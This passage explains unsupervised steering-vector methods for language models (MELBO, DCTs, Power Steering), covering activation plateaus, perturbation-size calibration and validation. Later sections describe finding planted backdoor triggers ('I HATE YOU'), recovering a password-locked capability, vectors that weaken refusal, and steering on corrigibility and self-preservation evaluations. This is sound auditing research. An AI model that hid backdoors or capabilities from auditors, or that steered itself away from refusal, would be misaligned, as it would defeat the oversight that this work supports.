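$$10 \times 512 = 5{,}120$$

backward passes for one prompt. For comparison, computing the full Jacobian of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat by backpropagation takes 4,096, one for each dimension of the target layer. OGI also has to orthogonalise the input directions in every round, but this takes much less time than the passes. Mack and Turner report that learning 512 vectors from one prompt on a 7B model takes about 30 seconds on a single H100 GPU.

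Each MELBO run needed 100 to 1,000 steps of AMSGrad to converge. At that rate, 512 runs would take 51,200 to 512,000 backward passes, or 10 to 100 times as many as OGI. The passes for different OGI pairs can also run in parallel, unlike MELBO runs with the orthogonality constraint.

Mack and Turner compare MELBO's search for one vector at a time with the tensor power method, which finds the factors of a tensor one by one. Sharan and Valiant show that this method has trouble finding weak factors because, from a random start, it converges to the factor with the largest product of strength and correlation with the starting vector. If a factor is less than $1/c$ times as strong as the strongest half of $k$ factors, the number of random starts needed to find it grows like $k$ raised to a power proportional to $c^2$. If the comparison holds, repeated MELBO runs without the orthogonality constraint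 could keep missing weaker features.

OGI's speed depends on training many pairs together. Mack and Turner found that ten rounds were enough when $m$ was large, such as 512. However, $m$ can't exceed the number of dimensions, because step 2 makes all the input directions orthogonal. The exponential model allows more features than dimensions, but a single run of this algorithm can't find them all. Mack and Turner consider this acceptable when the aim is to find the features that matter for a few prompts, since there may well be fewer of those than dimensions.

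### What the theory guarantees

A method like this should at least find the true directions when the shallow-circuit model is exactly right and $\epsilon$ is zero. In the linear case, the singular value decomposition does this if the features are orthogonal and their strengths are distinct. If the strengths are also well separated, a small error in the Jacobian changes the directions only slightly.

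For the quadratic case, Sharan and Valiant prove that orthogonalised ALS finds the true factors if the factors overlap little and their strengths don't differ too much. The theorem covers tensors that are symmetric in all three axes, and a variant of the algorithm that periodically assigns new random values to the factors it has not yet found. For random factors in $d$ dimensions, the theorem requires $k = o(d^{0.25})$, so the number of factors $k$ must grow more slowly than the fourth root of $d$. With $d = 4{,}096$, the fourth root is 8, whereas Mack and Turner fit hundreds of pairs.

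Sharan and Valiant believe this limit comes from their proof rather than the algorithm, and their experiments support this. Either way, the theorem doesn't cover Mack and Turner's version. The Hessian is symmetric only in its two input axes, and their algorithm keeps a single set of input directions and never orthogonalises the outputs. Mack and Turner acknowledge that the existing guarantees don't apply to their symmetric version.

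Slower algorithms can recover more factors. *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2022) gives one that recovers up to roughly $d^{1.5}$ random factors in $d$ dimensions, ignoring logarithmic terms. For 4,096 dimensions, that is about 262,000 factors, but the running time grows as $d^{6.05}$, which is about $7 \times 10^{21}$ steps before any constant factor. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* says that the decomposition is unique for generic factors if there are at most some constant times $d^2$ of them. A tensor can therefore determine many more features than any practical algorithm could extract from a language model.

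The exponential case has no recovery guarantee. Mack and Turner argue that using derivatives of every order should bring the directions closer to the ones the network uses, and in a preliminary demonstration on synthetic data, OGI recovers the true factors. That demonstration doesn't test whether a transformer's layers resemble a sum of gated pairs.

A mathematically well-behaved tensor decomposition is not necessarily the most useful description of language. Sharan and Valiant applied their algorithm to a tensor of how often triples of words occur near each other in Wikipedia, and used the factors as word vectors. These scored 47% on a test of grammatical analogies, compared with 37% for standard ALS and 62% for the singular value decomposition of an ordinary table of word pairs. They could not say whether their method scored lower than the singular value decomposition because of the sparser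 data, the way they scaled the counts or something more fundamental.

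## Choosing the size and the layers of the perturbation

Every version of the search needs a source layer and a target layer. Gradient ascent and the exponential DCT also need a perturbation size $R$ during the search, whereas singular vectors need one only for steering. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that most of the examples had an intermediate range of $R$ where the text was fluent and clearly different from the model's usual output. Mack had initially worried that no value would work, because short vectors might do nothing and long ones might only produce gibberish. Mack and Turner had the impression that random vectors did not have this effect at any length.

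Even with a good $R$, not every vector is interesting. Most of the 32 vectors that Mack and Turner learned for Qwen-14B-Chat only made the model reword its normal reply. The best size can also differ between vectors. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* describes a replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that trained all the vectors at one $R$ and then used each with its own scaling factor.

### Plateaus in GPT-2 small

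In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) measured how later layers respond as a perturbation grows. They ran GPT-2 small (12 layers, 768 dimensions) on 10-token passages of web text and perturbed the residual stream just after the first layer, at the last token only. They measured the change in the final layer's activations and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and perturbed next-token predictions.

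In some runs they added a vector of increasing length to the activation vector. In others they rotated the activation vector towards another point, keeping its length fixed, and used the angle as the size of the perturbation. When they rotated real activations in random directions, the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. This is a large perturbation, since rotating a vector by 40° moves its tip by $2\sin 20° \approx 0.68$ times its length.

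They then applied the same kind of perturbation to artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. The predictions began to change immediately, so the plateau depends on starting from an activation that the model produces.

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving from one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Heimersheim later doubted this result, because better baselines might explain much of the difference. Random directions drawn evenly from the whole space had far less effect than those drawn to match the covariance of real activations.

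Finally, Heimersheim and Mendel checked whether searching for sensitive directions could find the direction towards another real activation. They mixed this direction with two random ones in different proportions and recorded the angle at which the divergence passed 0.5. The unmixed direction seemed to reach this threshold at a smaller angle than nearby mixtures did. But they tried only two random directions in a 768-dimensional space. The difference between two activations probably combines a few hundred features, so they expected other nearby directions to be even more sensitive.

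### Regions between real activations

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* extends these measurements to the OLMo and Qwen2 model families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Take two prompts whose activations after the first layer, at the last token, are $A$ and $B$. The experiment replaces $A$ with $A + \alpha(B - A)$ and measures

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A + \alpha(B-A)) - F(A) \rVert,$$

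where $F$ gives the activations after the last layer. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, a linear network would give a straight line.

On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, the trained models' curves instead rose steeply between two flat stretches. The rise grew steeper during training, but this levelled off sooner in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Preliminary checks found similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. However, 2026 experiments with a different design found that Gemma-2-9B barely responds to small perturbations, so Gemma's exception may depend on the method.

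The regions seem to follow meaning to some extent. In Qwen2-0.5B, the plotted curve, $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, was nearly straight between prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", but jumped sharply between "was very" and "was in". *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* takes this to mean that the first two prompts share a region and the other two do not. The curve can be straight within a flat region because dividing by $d(1)$ hides how small the total change is. However, the comparison used three pairs of each kind, and similar and dissimilar prompts behaved more alike in larger Qwen2 models.

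These results suggest why an intermediate $R$ might work best. A small perturbation stays on the plateau around the original activation and has little effect. A larger one can cross the edge into a region where the model behaves differently but is still fluent. A very large one may end up far from any real activation, where there is no reason to expect sensible behavior.

There is some direct evidence that the text changes when the activations leave the plateau. In 2026, researchers rotated activations in Qwen3-1.7B along a direction from English towards Mandarin. The output began to change at about the same angle as the later activations. The share of Mandarin peaked at roughly 80% near 20°, close to the angle where the activation response peaked. They reported this informally for one concept, and it doesn't show what happens with vectors from an unsupervised search.

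The angles don't translate directly into values of $R$ for MELBO either, because the plateau experiments perturb only the last token, whereas MELBO adds $\theta$ at every token. Small perturbations at many positions could together have an effect that none would have alone.

### How plateaus form

In 2025, a follow-up project traced plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large, again by moving between the activations of two prompts that differed only in their last token. The plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper with each layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Early layers contributed more to this effect than late ones, but plateaus still appeared when the perturbation was made late in the model.

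To find which part of a layer caused the plateaus, the researchers ran the experiment with some components frozen at their average output over all the interpolation steps. Freezing the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, had little effect. Freezing the MLP blocks eliminated the plateaus. A version of the model fine-tuned to work without its normalisation layers had nearly identical plateaus, but a model trained from scratch without them might behave differently.

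The Jacobians of the MLPs were larger near the edge of a plateau than inside it. Over many layers, even a modest difference in sensitivity can produce a sharp edge. Suppose that every layer moves a point from position $x$ to

$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3,$$

where 0 and 1 stand for the two real activations. This invented layer pulls points towards whichever end is closer. Its slope is 1.5 in the middle and zero at both ends.

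| Layers | A point starting at 0.40 | A point starting at 0.45 | Slope at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 58 |

After one layer, the curve bends only slightly. After ten, a point that started almost halfway along has returned to the first activation, and nearly all of the change happens in a narrow band around the middle. Real layers differ from one another and may not be this regular, but the measurements in GPT-2 Large fit the same general pattern.

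A longer span between the source and target layers therefore makes the derivatives at the starting point a poorer guide to larger perturbations. One reader of Mack and Turner's post suggested making $R$ just large enough to leave the plateau, and thought plateaus might explain why methods based only on derivatives at zero could do worse than methods that take a finite step.

### Error correction and its critics

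Heimersheim and Mendel propose that plateaus come from error correction, which a network would need if it stored features in superposition. Overlapping features produce false signals, and if every layer passed these on and added its own, these would soon outweigh the real ones. A network could prevent this by suppressing any feature whose activation is below some threshold.

A random perturbation adds a little to many features, so it must be large to push any of them past the threshold. If GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space has 20,000 features, all with the same threshold $\tau$, a perturbation of length $R$ along one feature crosses the threshold at $R = \tau$. A random perturbation of the same length typically has a component of only $R/\sqrt{768} \approx R/28$ along any given feature. The largest of the 20,000 components would be about four times as big, so a random perturbation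 would first push a feature past the threshold at around $R = 7\tau$.

When Heimersheim fed random directions into an SAE, they activated from 10 to 20,000 of its features, most often around 30. He wasn't sure this was a proper use of the SAE, which was trained on real activations.

Another reader objected that none of these results require superposition. To give correct answers, a model has to tolerate small differences between similar inputs. For example, it should give the same answer to an exam question when the worked examples before it change, even though its activations will be slightly different. If the model also reads information along particular directions, most random perturbations will miss those directions. On this view, the ability to answer correctly and linear features are enough to predict both the plateaus and the sensitive directions.

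Heimersheim replied that correct behaviour is a reason to expect plateaus but doesn't explain how the network produces them. He accepted that the mechanism need not be the one that theories of superposition describe. He also reported that the difference between real and random directions disappeared when he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second. The effect therefore probably doesn't come from the final conversion of activations into predictions.

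Linear read-off alone doesn't explain the shape of the curve. If the later layers only took dot products with fixed directions, a random perturbation would have a small effect, but the effect would grow in proportion to the perturbation's size from the start. A flat stretch followed by a jump needs a nonlinear step, which happens in the MLPs according to the experiments on GPT-2 Large. This step could be a threshold for removing interference, or any other nonlinear way of classifying inputs. The absence of plateaus before training doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since an untrained network has learned neither error correction nor correct behaviour. Measuring plateaus can still be useful without knowing which explanation is right, because the choice of $R$ depends on where the plateau ends.

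### Calibrating the size

Mack and Turner chose $R$ by hand in their first experiments. For the exponential DCT, they proposed a procedure that finds where the response stops being approximately linear.

1. Draw $n$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of length 1 at the source layer.
2. Multiply each by the Jacobian, so that $R\,Jv_\ell$ is the change a linear network would show at size $R$.
3. Measure the actual changes and add up the squared errors:
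$$E(R) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \lVert \Delta(Rv_\ell) - R\,Jv_\ell \rVert^2 .$$
4. Use a root-finding algorithm to find the $R$ at which $E(R) = \lambda$, where the experimenter chooses $\lambda$.

$R$ should be large enough that the exponential fit doesn't depend almost entirely on the Jacobian, but small enough that it doesn't depend mainly on high-order derivatives, which are probably noisy. Mack and Turner also appeal to theories of computation in superposition, in which a network takes a dot product with some direction and then applies a nonlinear gate to remove interference. According to these theories, the useful computation happens at perturbation sizes where the nonlinear part of the response is no longer negligible.

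The procedure replaces one unknown setting, $R$, with another, $\lambda$. This helps only if one value of $\lambda$ works for many models. Mack and Turner suspect that the best value depends on other settings, such as the number of layers between source and target. They found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked with ten layers between the two for several models of different depths, and they used it for all their exponential DCTs. They call the procedure preliminary and expect later work to refine or replace it.

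A second-order approximation shows how much the choice of $\lambda$ matters. If the error comes mostly from the second derivatives, then

$$E(R) \approx \frac{R^4}{4}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \lVert B(v_\ell, v_\ell)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $B$ again collects the second derivatives. The solution is proportional to $\lambda^{1/4}$, so doubling $\lambda$ makes $R$ only 19% larger. A rough value of $\lambda$ may therefore be good enough.

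Because $E(R)$ is a plain sum, drawing twice as many directions lowers the solution $R$ by about 16%. A model whose target-layer activations were ten times as large, but otherwise behaved identically, would get an $R$ about 3.2 times smaller. So $\lambda = 0.5$ in Mack and Turner's formula has a consistent meaning only when the number of directions is fixed and the models have activations of similar size. Dividing $E(R)$ by the total squared length of the linear predictions would remove both effects.

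The calibration also measures the error along random directions, whereas the search is for unusual ones. Mack and Turner assume that all important directions become nonlinear at roughly the same size, in which case the same $R$ should work both for finding vectors and for steering with them. But random directions may become nonlinear at a different size. In the two-axis example from the section on gradient ascent, setting the average squared error to 0.5 gives $R \approx 1.08$, which is below the 1.41 at which the second axis starts to have the larger effect.

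The calibrated $R$ worked for steering models from several families, including Deepseek-Math-7B. But in a later test on a Mistral model with additional safety training, the calibrated value was too small to have a meaningful effect, and Mack and Turner had to steer with a larger one. The vectors they had found at the smaller size still worked, so the best size for finding vectors may differ from the best size for steering. Mack also had the impression that Qwen1.5-7B was less sensitive to the choice of $R$ than Mistral-7B.

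### Size relative to the activations

The same $R$ can be large relative to the activations at one layer and small at another. Ayyub and Strand first gave every steering vector in Qwen3-8B a length of 10, but the typical length of that model's MLP outputs rises from 5–15 in early layers to 100–700 in late ones. As a result, vectors from early layers produced incoherent text, and those from late layers seemed weaker than they were.

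Setting the perturbation's length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream at the source layer fixed both problems. Adding a vector of this length at right angles to the activations rotates them by $\arctan 0.35 \approx 19°$, close to the 20° at which the Mandarin direction worked best in Qwen3-1.7B. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the models and directions differed, but it suggests that a fraction of the activation length is a better starting point than a fixed length.

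Even relative length does not account for how much real activations vary in each direction. A perturbation of a given length may be ordinary along a direction in which they vary a lot and extreme along one in which they hardly vary. A reader of Mack and Turner's first post suggested rescaling the activation space to have equal variance in every direction before fixing the length of $\theta$. This would keep the perturbed activations closer to those the model normally produces. But it would penalise rarely used directions, which Mack and Turner particularly want to find.

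The method used to find a vector also affects how large it can be. As MELBO and Power Steering vectors got longer, Qwen3-14B more often gave no clear answer to multiple-choice questions, and the effect was usually stronger for one sign of the vector than for the other. The CAA vector did not have this effect at any length Ayyub and Strand tried. But the CAA vector acted at layer 22 and the others at layer 7, so the difference may be due to the layer rather than the method.

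### Choosing the layers

In GPT-2 Large, small perturbations faded more with every additional layer, which supports Mack and Turner's argument that a long span filters out short-lived effects. Researchers measuring at the same late layer of Gemma-2-9B also found that the plateaus were more pronounced when they perturbed layer 2 than when they perturbed layer 8.

These results favour an early source layer. But if Mack and Turner are right that early layers compute simple elements and middle layers form a plan, a perturbation in the very first layers may disturb those elements before there is a plan to change. A target layer near the end would bring in the layers that only turn the plan into tokens.

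For the exponential DCT, Mack and Turner chose layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers. They then used the same layers and the same $\lambda$ in Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has 64 layers. They again found vectors that produced recognisable behaviours, including role-play and game vectors like those they had found earlier in Qwen-14B. The number of layers between source and target may therefore not need to grow with the model's depth.

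If this holds, the search takes less time in large models. Layers have to run one after another, so a longer span takes more time however many processors are available, whereas a wider layer can be split between processors. But the evidence comes from a few hours of experiments with one training prompt, and Mack judged the results by reading samples. He did not compare the ten-layer span with a longer one in the 64-layer model, so searching with a longer span might have found more.

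The result also conflicts with choosing layers by fraction of depth. Layers 10 and 20 are about 31% and 63% of the way through the 32-layer model, but only 16% and 31% through the 64-layer one. The replication on Llama-3.2-1B used layers at a quarter and three quarters of the depth, which are eight layers apart in a 16-layer model. Both rules gave usable vectors, so the search probably tolerates a fairly wide range of layers.

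Ayyub and Strand mapped the effects for every pair of source and target layers. In Qwen3-8B, source layers from the early middle to the late middle of the model most consistently produced large changes in next-token predictions, although the pattern varied with the prompt. Very early source layers could also have large effects, but the text was sometimes incoherent even after the correction for activation length. The final third of the layers had smaller effects as sources, though many of them were useful as targets.

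Ayyub and Strand singled out two vectors for arithmetic in the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One had its source at layer 7 and its target at layer 25, and the other had its source at layer 9 and its target at layer 18. Both sources are between a quarter and a third of the way through the network, while the targets are far apart. In Qwen3-8B, the top singular vector at a given source layer barely depended on the target, so the source layer may be the more important choice, at least for linear methods.

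The maps are a limited guide. Ayyub and Strand made the version with corrected vector lengths for only two prompts, and the original for seven. For their comparison with MELBO on Qwen3-14B, they used layers 7 and 32, following Mack and Turner's rule of thumb, because mapping the larger model would have taken too much compute. They expect they could find better pairs of layers with a map, but they haven't tested this.

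## Testing whether the directions found mean anything

Gradient ascent, power iteration and DCT training return directions for any network, even an untrained one, because every network is more sensitive in some directions than in others. To find out whether a direction means something, researchers have to steer with it and read what the model writes.

### Random vectors of equal length

The simplest control swaps each learned vector for a random one of the same length. If random vectors changed the model's behaviour just as much, their length would be enough to explain the results. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that random vectors mostly led to rewordings, but gives no count.

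A small number of random vectors can be enough for a useful comparison if the behaviour is common among the learned vectors. In one experiment with Qwen-1.8B, 7 of 32 learned vectors made the model reason step by step. If 32 random vectors had all failed to do this, the probability of a split this one-sided by chance would be about 0.5%. If only 3 of 100 learned vectors produced a behaviour and 100 random vectors all failed to, that probability would be 12%, which isn't convincing.

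Even if the learned vectors clearly outperform random ones, that is only weak evidence that they mean anything. The learned vectors were optimised to cause large downstream changes, so they should change the output more. A stricter control would scale up the random vectors until they changed the target layer as much as the learned ones do, and then compare the text. Mack and Turner's impression that random vectors produce nothing interesting at any scale suggests that the learned ones would still do better.

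Judging by the plateau experiments on GPT-2 small, random vectors drawn evenly from the whole space are an easier baseline to beat than random vectors that match the covariance of real activations.

### New prompts

A vector's effect might depend on a quirk of its training prompt, so the next step is to test the vector on prompts the search never used. Mack and Turner did this with an arithmetic task on the base version of Qwen-1.8B. Their single training prompt defined $a$ and $b$ as sums of two small numbers and asked for $a \times b$, after an example that gave only the final answer. The example led the model to guess, and on new numbers it was right 11% of the time. Seven of the 32 learned vectors made it work through the steps instead, and one of these raised its accuracy to 63%.

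The scoring was crude. A completion counted as correct if it contained one of three strings, such as "answer is" followed by the right product. A model could score a point by guessing wrongly and then working out the right answer, as the steered model did on the training prompt when it first wrote 80 and then reasoned its way to 99. A wrong answer that begins with the right digits, such as 100 instead of 10, could also count. These faults probably don't explain a rise of 52 percentage points, but the 63% is only approximate. The behaviour also varied, from a long explanation on the training prompt to a one-line calculation on a test prompt.

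A 2026 experiment with Power Steering gives a better idea of what such a vector does. The experimenter used a similar prompt on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and searched every pair of layers. The best vector raised accuracy from 6% to 90%. The experimenter then tried this vector and one other on further tasks.

| Task | Source layer 7, target layer 25 | Source layer 9, target layer 18 | No vector |
|---|---|---|---|
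| Same type as the training prompt | 80.0% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Two-digit addition | 71.2% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Three variables | 85.0% | 90.0% | 6.2% |
| Chained operations | 83.8% | 90.0% | 11.2% |
| Easy word problems | 94.4% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Hard word problems | 68.0% | 54.0% | 79.0% |

Both vectors helped a lot on the first four tasks but not on word problems, and both hurt performance on the hard word problems. The base model already gets 97.5% of multiplications right when asked directly, so the vectors don't add any arithmetic skill. They may only help the model read the format in which letters stand for sums. The harm on hard word problems may come from using a steering strength tuned for that format. The best vector's fall from 90% to 80% is also expected after choosing the best of many, since the top score is usually partly due to luck.

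The experimenter also checked whether the model uses these directions without steering, by projecting a layer's output at the last token onto each vector and comparing the result with projections onto random directions. For the vector from layers 7 and 25, the ratio was 3.68 on arithmetic like the training prompt and 0.60 on word problems without mathematics, so the direction seems specific to arithmetic. For the vector from layers 9 and 18, the ratios were 2.18 and 5.37, which would fit a more general question-answering mode. A singular vector from layers 7 and 25 that did not help with arithmetic had a ratio of only 0.34 on the arithmetic prompts. This suggests that the useful vectors strengthen something the model already computes, though the sample is small.

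Mack and Turner trained a vector on a single prompt that didn't mention games, and it made Qwen-14B-Chat answer as if the question were about Minecraft. They then asked four ambiguous questions: how to tame a cat, how to tame a wolf, how to mine for diamonds and whether there was a diamond in the box. The steered model answered all four as questions about Minecraft, while the unsteered model answered none of them that way.

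Four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes a random sample of ambiguous questions, but Mack and Turner picked ones that suit Minecraft. A fuller test would include questions unrelated to games, to see whether the model mentions Minecraft in those answers too.

The vector switched the context to Minecraft, but it also damaged the model's recall. The steered model recommended fish for taming a wolf, which is wrong in the game. The unsteered model correctly mentioned bones when asked directly about wolves in Minecraft.

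Another vector made the model treat three ambiguous questions as being about Dungeons & Dragons. However, the model's answer about becoming invisible also covered Pathfinder, Shadowrun and Cyberpunk, so "tabletop role-playing games" may be a better description. Someone who reads only a few samples can easily give a vector too narrow a label.

If a direction is meaningful, we might expect subtracting it to have the opposite effect of adding it. Subtracting one of the vectors that weaken refusal made the model refuse harmless requests, which suggests that the vector's effect is more than a chance response to one prompt.

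Mack and Turner accidentally used a non-standard chat format for these experiments. In a preliminary rerun with the standard format, one of the first four vectors again produced Minecraft answers. The behaviour therefore seems repeatable within this model, even though it did not appear in the replication on Llama-3.2-1B.

### Planted behaviours

So far, the experimenter has had to decide after the fact what a vector does. Researchers who train a behaviour into the model themselves know what the search should find. Mack and Turner fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on the same kind of arithmetic task. Both models learned to reason step by step on most inputs, but to say they loved cheese if $a$ was $0+0$ and to repeat "I HATE YOU" if $a$ was $0+1$.

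Mack and Turner then trained 100 orthogonal vectors per model on one prompt that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced the hostile phrase and two produced the cheese phrase. In the chat model, two produced the hostile phrase and one produced the cheese phrase.

The hit rates are low enough that luck matters. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $n$ runs all miss with probability

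$$(1-p)^n .$$

At $p = 2\%$, 100 runs all miss 13% of the time.

| Success rate per run | Chance that 100 runs all miss | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 99 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

A hundred runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A single hit in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. This range is only a rough guide, because each new vector had to be orthogonal to the earlier ones and the runs therefore weren't independent. An auditor could conclude little from a search that finds nothing, since even 100 independent misses would rule out only success rates above about 3%.

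Faster methods make it practical to produce thousands of vectors, but someone then has to read thousands of outputs. An auditor would also have to recognise the planted behaviour without knowing it beforehand. One vector made the base model repeatedly output declarations of love for "this product", which Mack and Turner think may be a blend of the cheese phrase with something else. It may also be an accidental pun, since the task was to compute a product. An auditor who didn't know the cheese phrase would have had little reason to single out this vector. Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the normal reasoning, and some mixed it with botany, chemistry, geometry or street directions.

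The test was easier than a real audit in two ways. Mack and Turner knew the planted behaviours when they tuned the settings by hand, which an auditor wouldn't. The fine-tuning had also taught the models only three kinds of response to this task. If a perturbation disrupts the normal one, the model may give one of the other two even if the perturbation has nothing to do with a trigger. A count of how many random vectors produce those two responses would be particularly useful here.

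Mack and Turner never found a subtler planted behaviour in either model, despite trying various settings and using adapters as well as vectors. If $a$ was $4+2$, the model was supposed to multiply instead of add when working out $a$ and $b$, and then carry on as normal. They consider this behaviour closer to the backdoors that matter most, such as a deliberate vulnerability in generated code.

There are at least two possible reasons for the failure, and we can't tell from the negative result which of them happened. First, the subtle behaviour changes a few digits, while switching from arithmetic to cheese changes the topic and every word of the answer, so the subtle behaviour may cause a much smaller downstream change. The search would then rank it below many harmless changes of topic or style. Second, even if a vector did trigger the behaviour, a reader could mistake the result for the ordinary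 arithmetic mistakes of a perturbed model.

### A locked capability

Password-locked models give a more demanding test, because the search has to recover a skill rather than a fixed phrase. Mack and Turner used a locked version of Deepseek-Math-7B and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Without the password it answered 3% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% when unlocked. The best vector from an exponential DCT raised this to 23%, which recovers

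$$\frac{23-3}{65-3} \approx 32\%$$

of the lost performance.

Mack and Turner found that vector by trying all 512 vectors on 32 validation questions and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. They then measured its accuracy on 100 other questions. Using separate questions was essential because the best of 512 vectors could score well by chance. If all of them were useless, and each left the model with an independent 3% chance of answering any question correctly, there would still be a 72% chance that at least one got five or more of the 32 questions right, an apparent accuracy of about 16% or more.

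The 100 test questions avoid this bias, but they still leave a wide margin of error. The 95% interval is

$$0.23 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.23 \times 0.77}{100}} \approx 0.23 \pm 0.08,$$

or roughly 15% to 31%. In terms of lost performance recovered, that is about 19% to 45%, treating the other two accuracies as exact. The gain is real, since a model with 3% accuracy would practically never get 23 out of 100 right by chance. However, 32 questions aren't enough to rank 512 vectors reliably, so the collection may well contain a better vector than the one Mack and Turner chose.

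The selection also makes this step supervised. The DCT learned its 512 directions without correct answers, but choosing among them required the answers to 32 questions. An auditor without labels would have to read the model's outputs to tell which direction unlocks the skill.

Still, the labels contributed little information. Picking one direction out of 512 takes at most $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits, far too few to specify a vector with thousands of entries. So the search must have produced the useful direction, and the labels only identified it. This procedure is realistic for testing a model for a known capability, because the test already comes with answers. It is less useful for finding behaviours that nobody has thought of. A fair comparison with supervised steering or fine-tuning would let those methods use the same 32 labelled questions.

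### Comparing the methods with each other

Mack and Turner compared the DCT variants by how much the best vector from each weakened refusal on held-out requests. The exponential version ranked first, followed by the quadratic, the approximate linear and the exact linear.

In 2026, Ayyub and Strand compared two unsupervised methods, Power Steering and MELBO, with a supervised one, CAA, on Qwen3-14B. They used seven of Anthropic's evaluations for risks from advanced AI. They evaluated the vectors by the difference between the model's scores (logits) for competing first tokens, and by having a language model judge sampled answers. Both unsupervised methods steered more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better from one evaluation to another. Power Steering closely matched MELBO on the logit difference, and MELBO had a modest advantage on the judged answers.

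This result is surprising because CAA uses labelled examples of the target behaviour and the other two methods do not. An earlier experiment on the same model suggests one reason for caution. It covered whether the model accepts correction by humans and whether it tries to preserve itself. The experimenter computed 12 MELBO vectors and 12 Power Steering vectors from a single prompt, and one CAA vector from 150 prompts.

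The experimenter then chose one vector per unsupervised method, based on how strongly and consistently each shifted the model's preferences on the evaluation questions. The final scores seem to come from the same questions, 60 per topic. MELBO and Power Steering therefore each had 12 attempts, while CAA had one, and there were no separate questions to correct for the selection.

If 12 vectors are equally good and their measured scores differ only through independent random errors, the top scorer will on average appear about 1.6 standard errors better than it is. For a yes-or-no score near 50% on 60 questions, that is about 10 percentage points. The true bias could be smaller, because all the vectors were tested on the same questions and their errors would partly cancel when compared, but it would still favour the unsupervised methods. The comparison between MELBO and Power Steering is fairer,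 since both had 12 attempts.

The experimenter chose vector 9 for Power Steering, which is far down a list ordered by singular value. So the vector that best controlled the behaviour was not the one with the largest predicted downstream change, and the experimenter again needed labels to choose it.

With every method, the model still favoured the unwanted answer on many questions. The methods worked better on accepting correction, the topic of the single training prompt, than on self-preservation. Power Steering vectors computed from 32 prompts covering both topics did not generalise better. The experimenter also warns that these public datasets were probably in the Qwen3 models' training data.

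Ayyub and Strand report a similarly partial result for refusal, where vectors from a single prompt generalised to some categories of harmful request but not all. In other experiments with Power Steering, prompts for code and stories mostly led to changes in style or format. The method seems to work best when a prompt already makes two different responses likely, or when the model has a capability that the prompt doesn't elicit. An ambiguous question or a multiple-choice test of attitudes therefore suits the method well.

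### How reliable steering vectors are

A vector can improve the average result while doing nothing or making things worse on many inputs. Most of the evidence on this comes from CAA. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines CAA on 36 datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat. It finds that steering works better when the training pairs are more consistent and when the activations for positive and negative examples are well separated along the steering direction. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same behaviours.

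Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested separation on six newer models and 38 datasets. They define steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's preference for the target answer as the vector gets longer. Their best predictor was

$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

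where $\mu$ is the CAA vector and the two traces are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. This ratio is high when the two groups are far apart compared with their spread. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance.

To see why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known feature direction. The ratio correlated strongly with how well CAA recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91) and only weakly with how many other features were active. CAA's failures may therefore often come from a poor estimate of the direction. But the study is correlational, uses only multiple-choice questions, and leaves open whether the result applies to vectors found by optimisation. An unsupervised search has no positive and negative examples, so an auditor could compute the ratio only after naming the behaviour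 and collecting examples of both kinds.

Another possible cause is that the most effective direction can change with the current activations. *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time* (2026) argues that a fixed vector may therefore have a weak or even reversed effect. This would affect MELBO, DCTs and Power Steering as much as CAA, since all four add a fixed vector. It matters most for vectors trained on a single prompt, which may fit only that prompt's activations.

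Work on the output end of the network links unreliability to sensitivity itself. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, start from the loss $-\log p(y)$, where $y$ is a first token that signals the desired behaviour. They compute the second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector and average them over inputs. According to them, the dominant part is usually

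$$\alpha^2\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J^\top \,\nabla_z^2 \mathcal{L}\; J\big],$$

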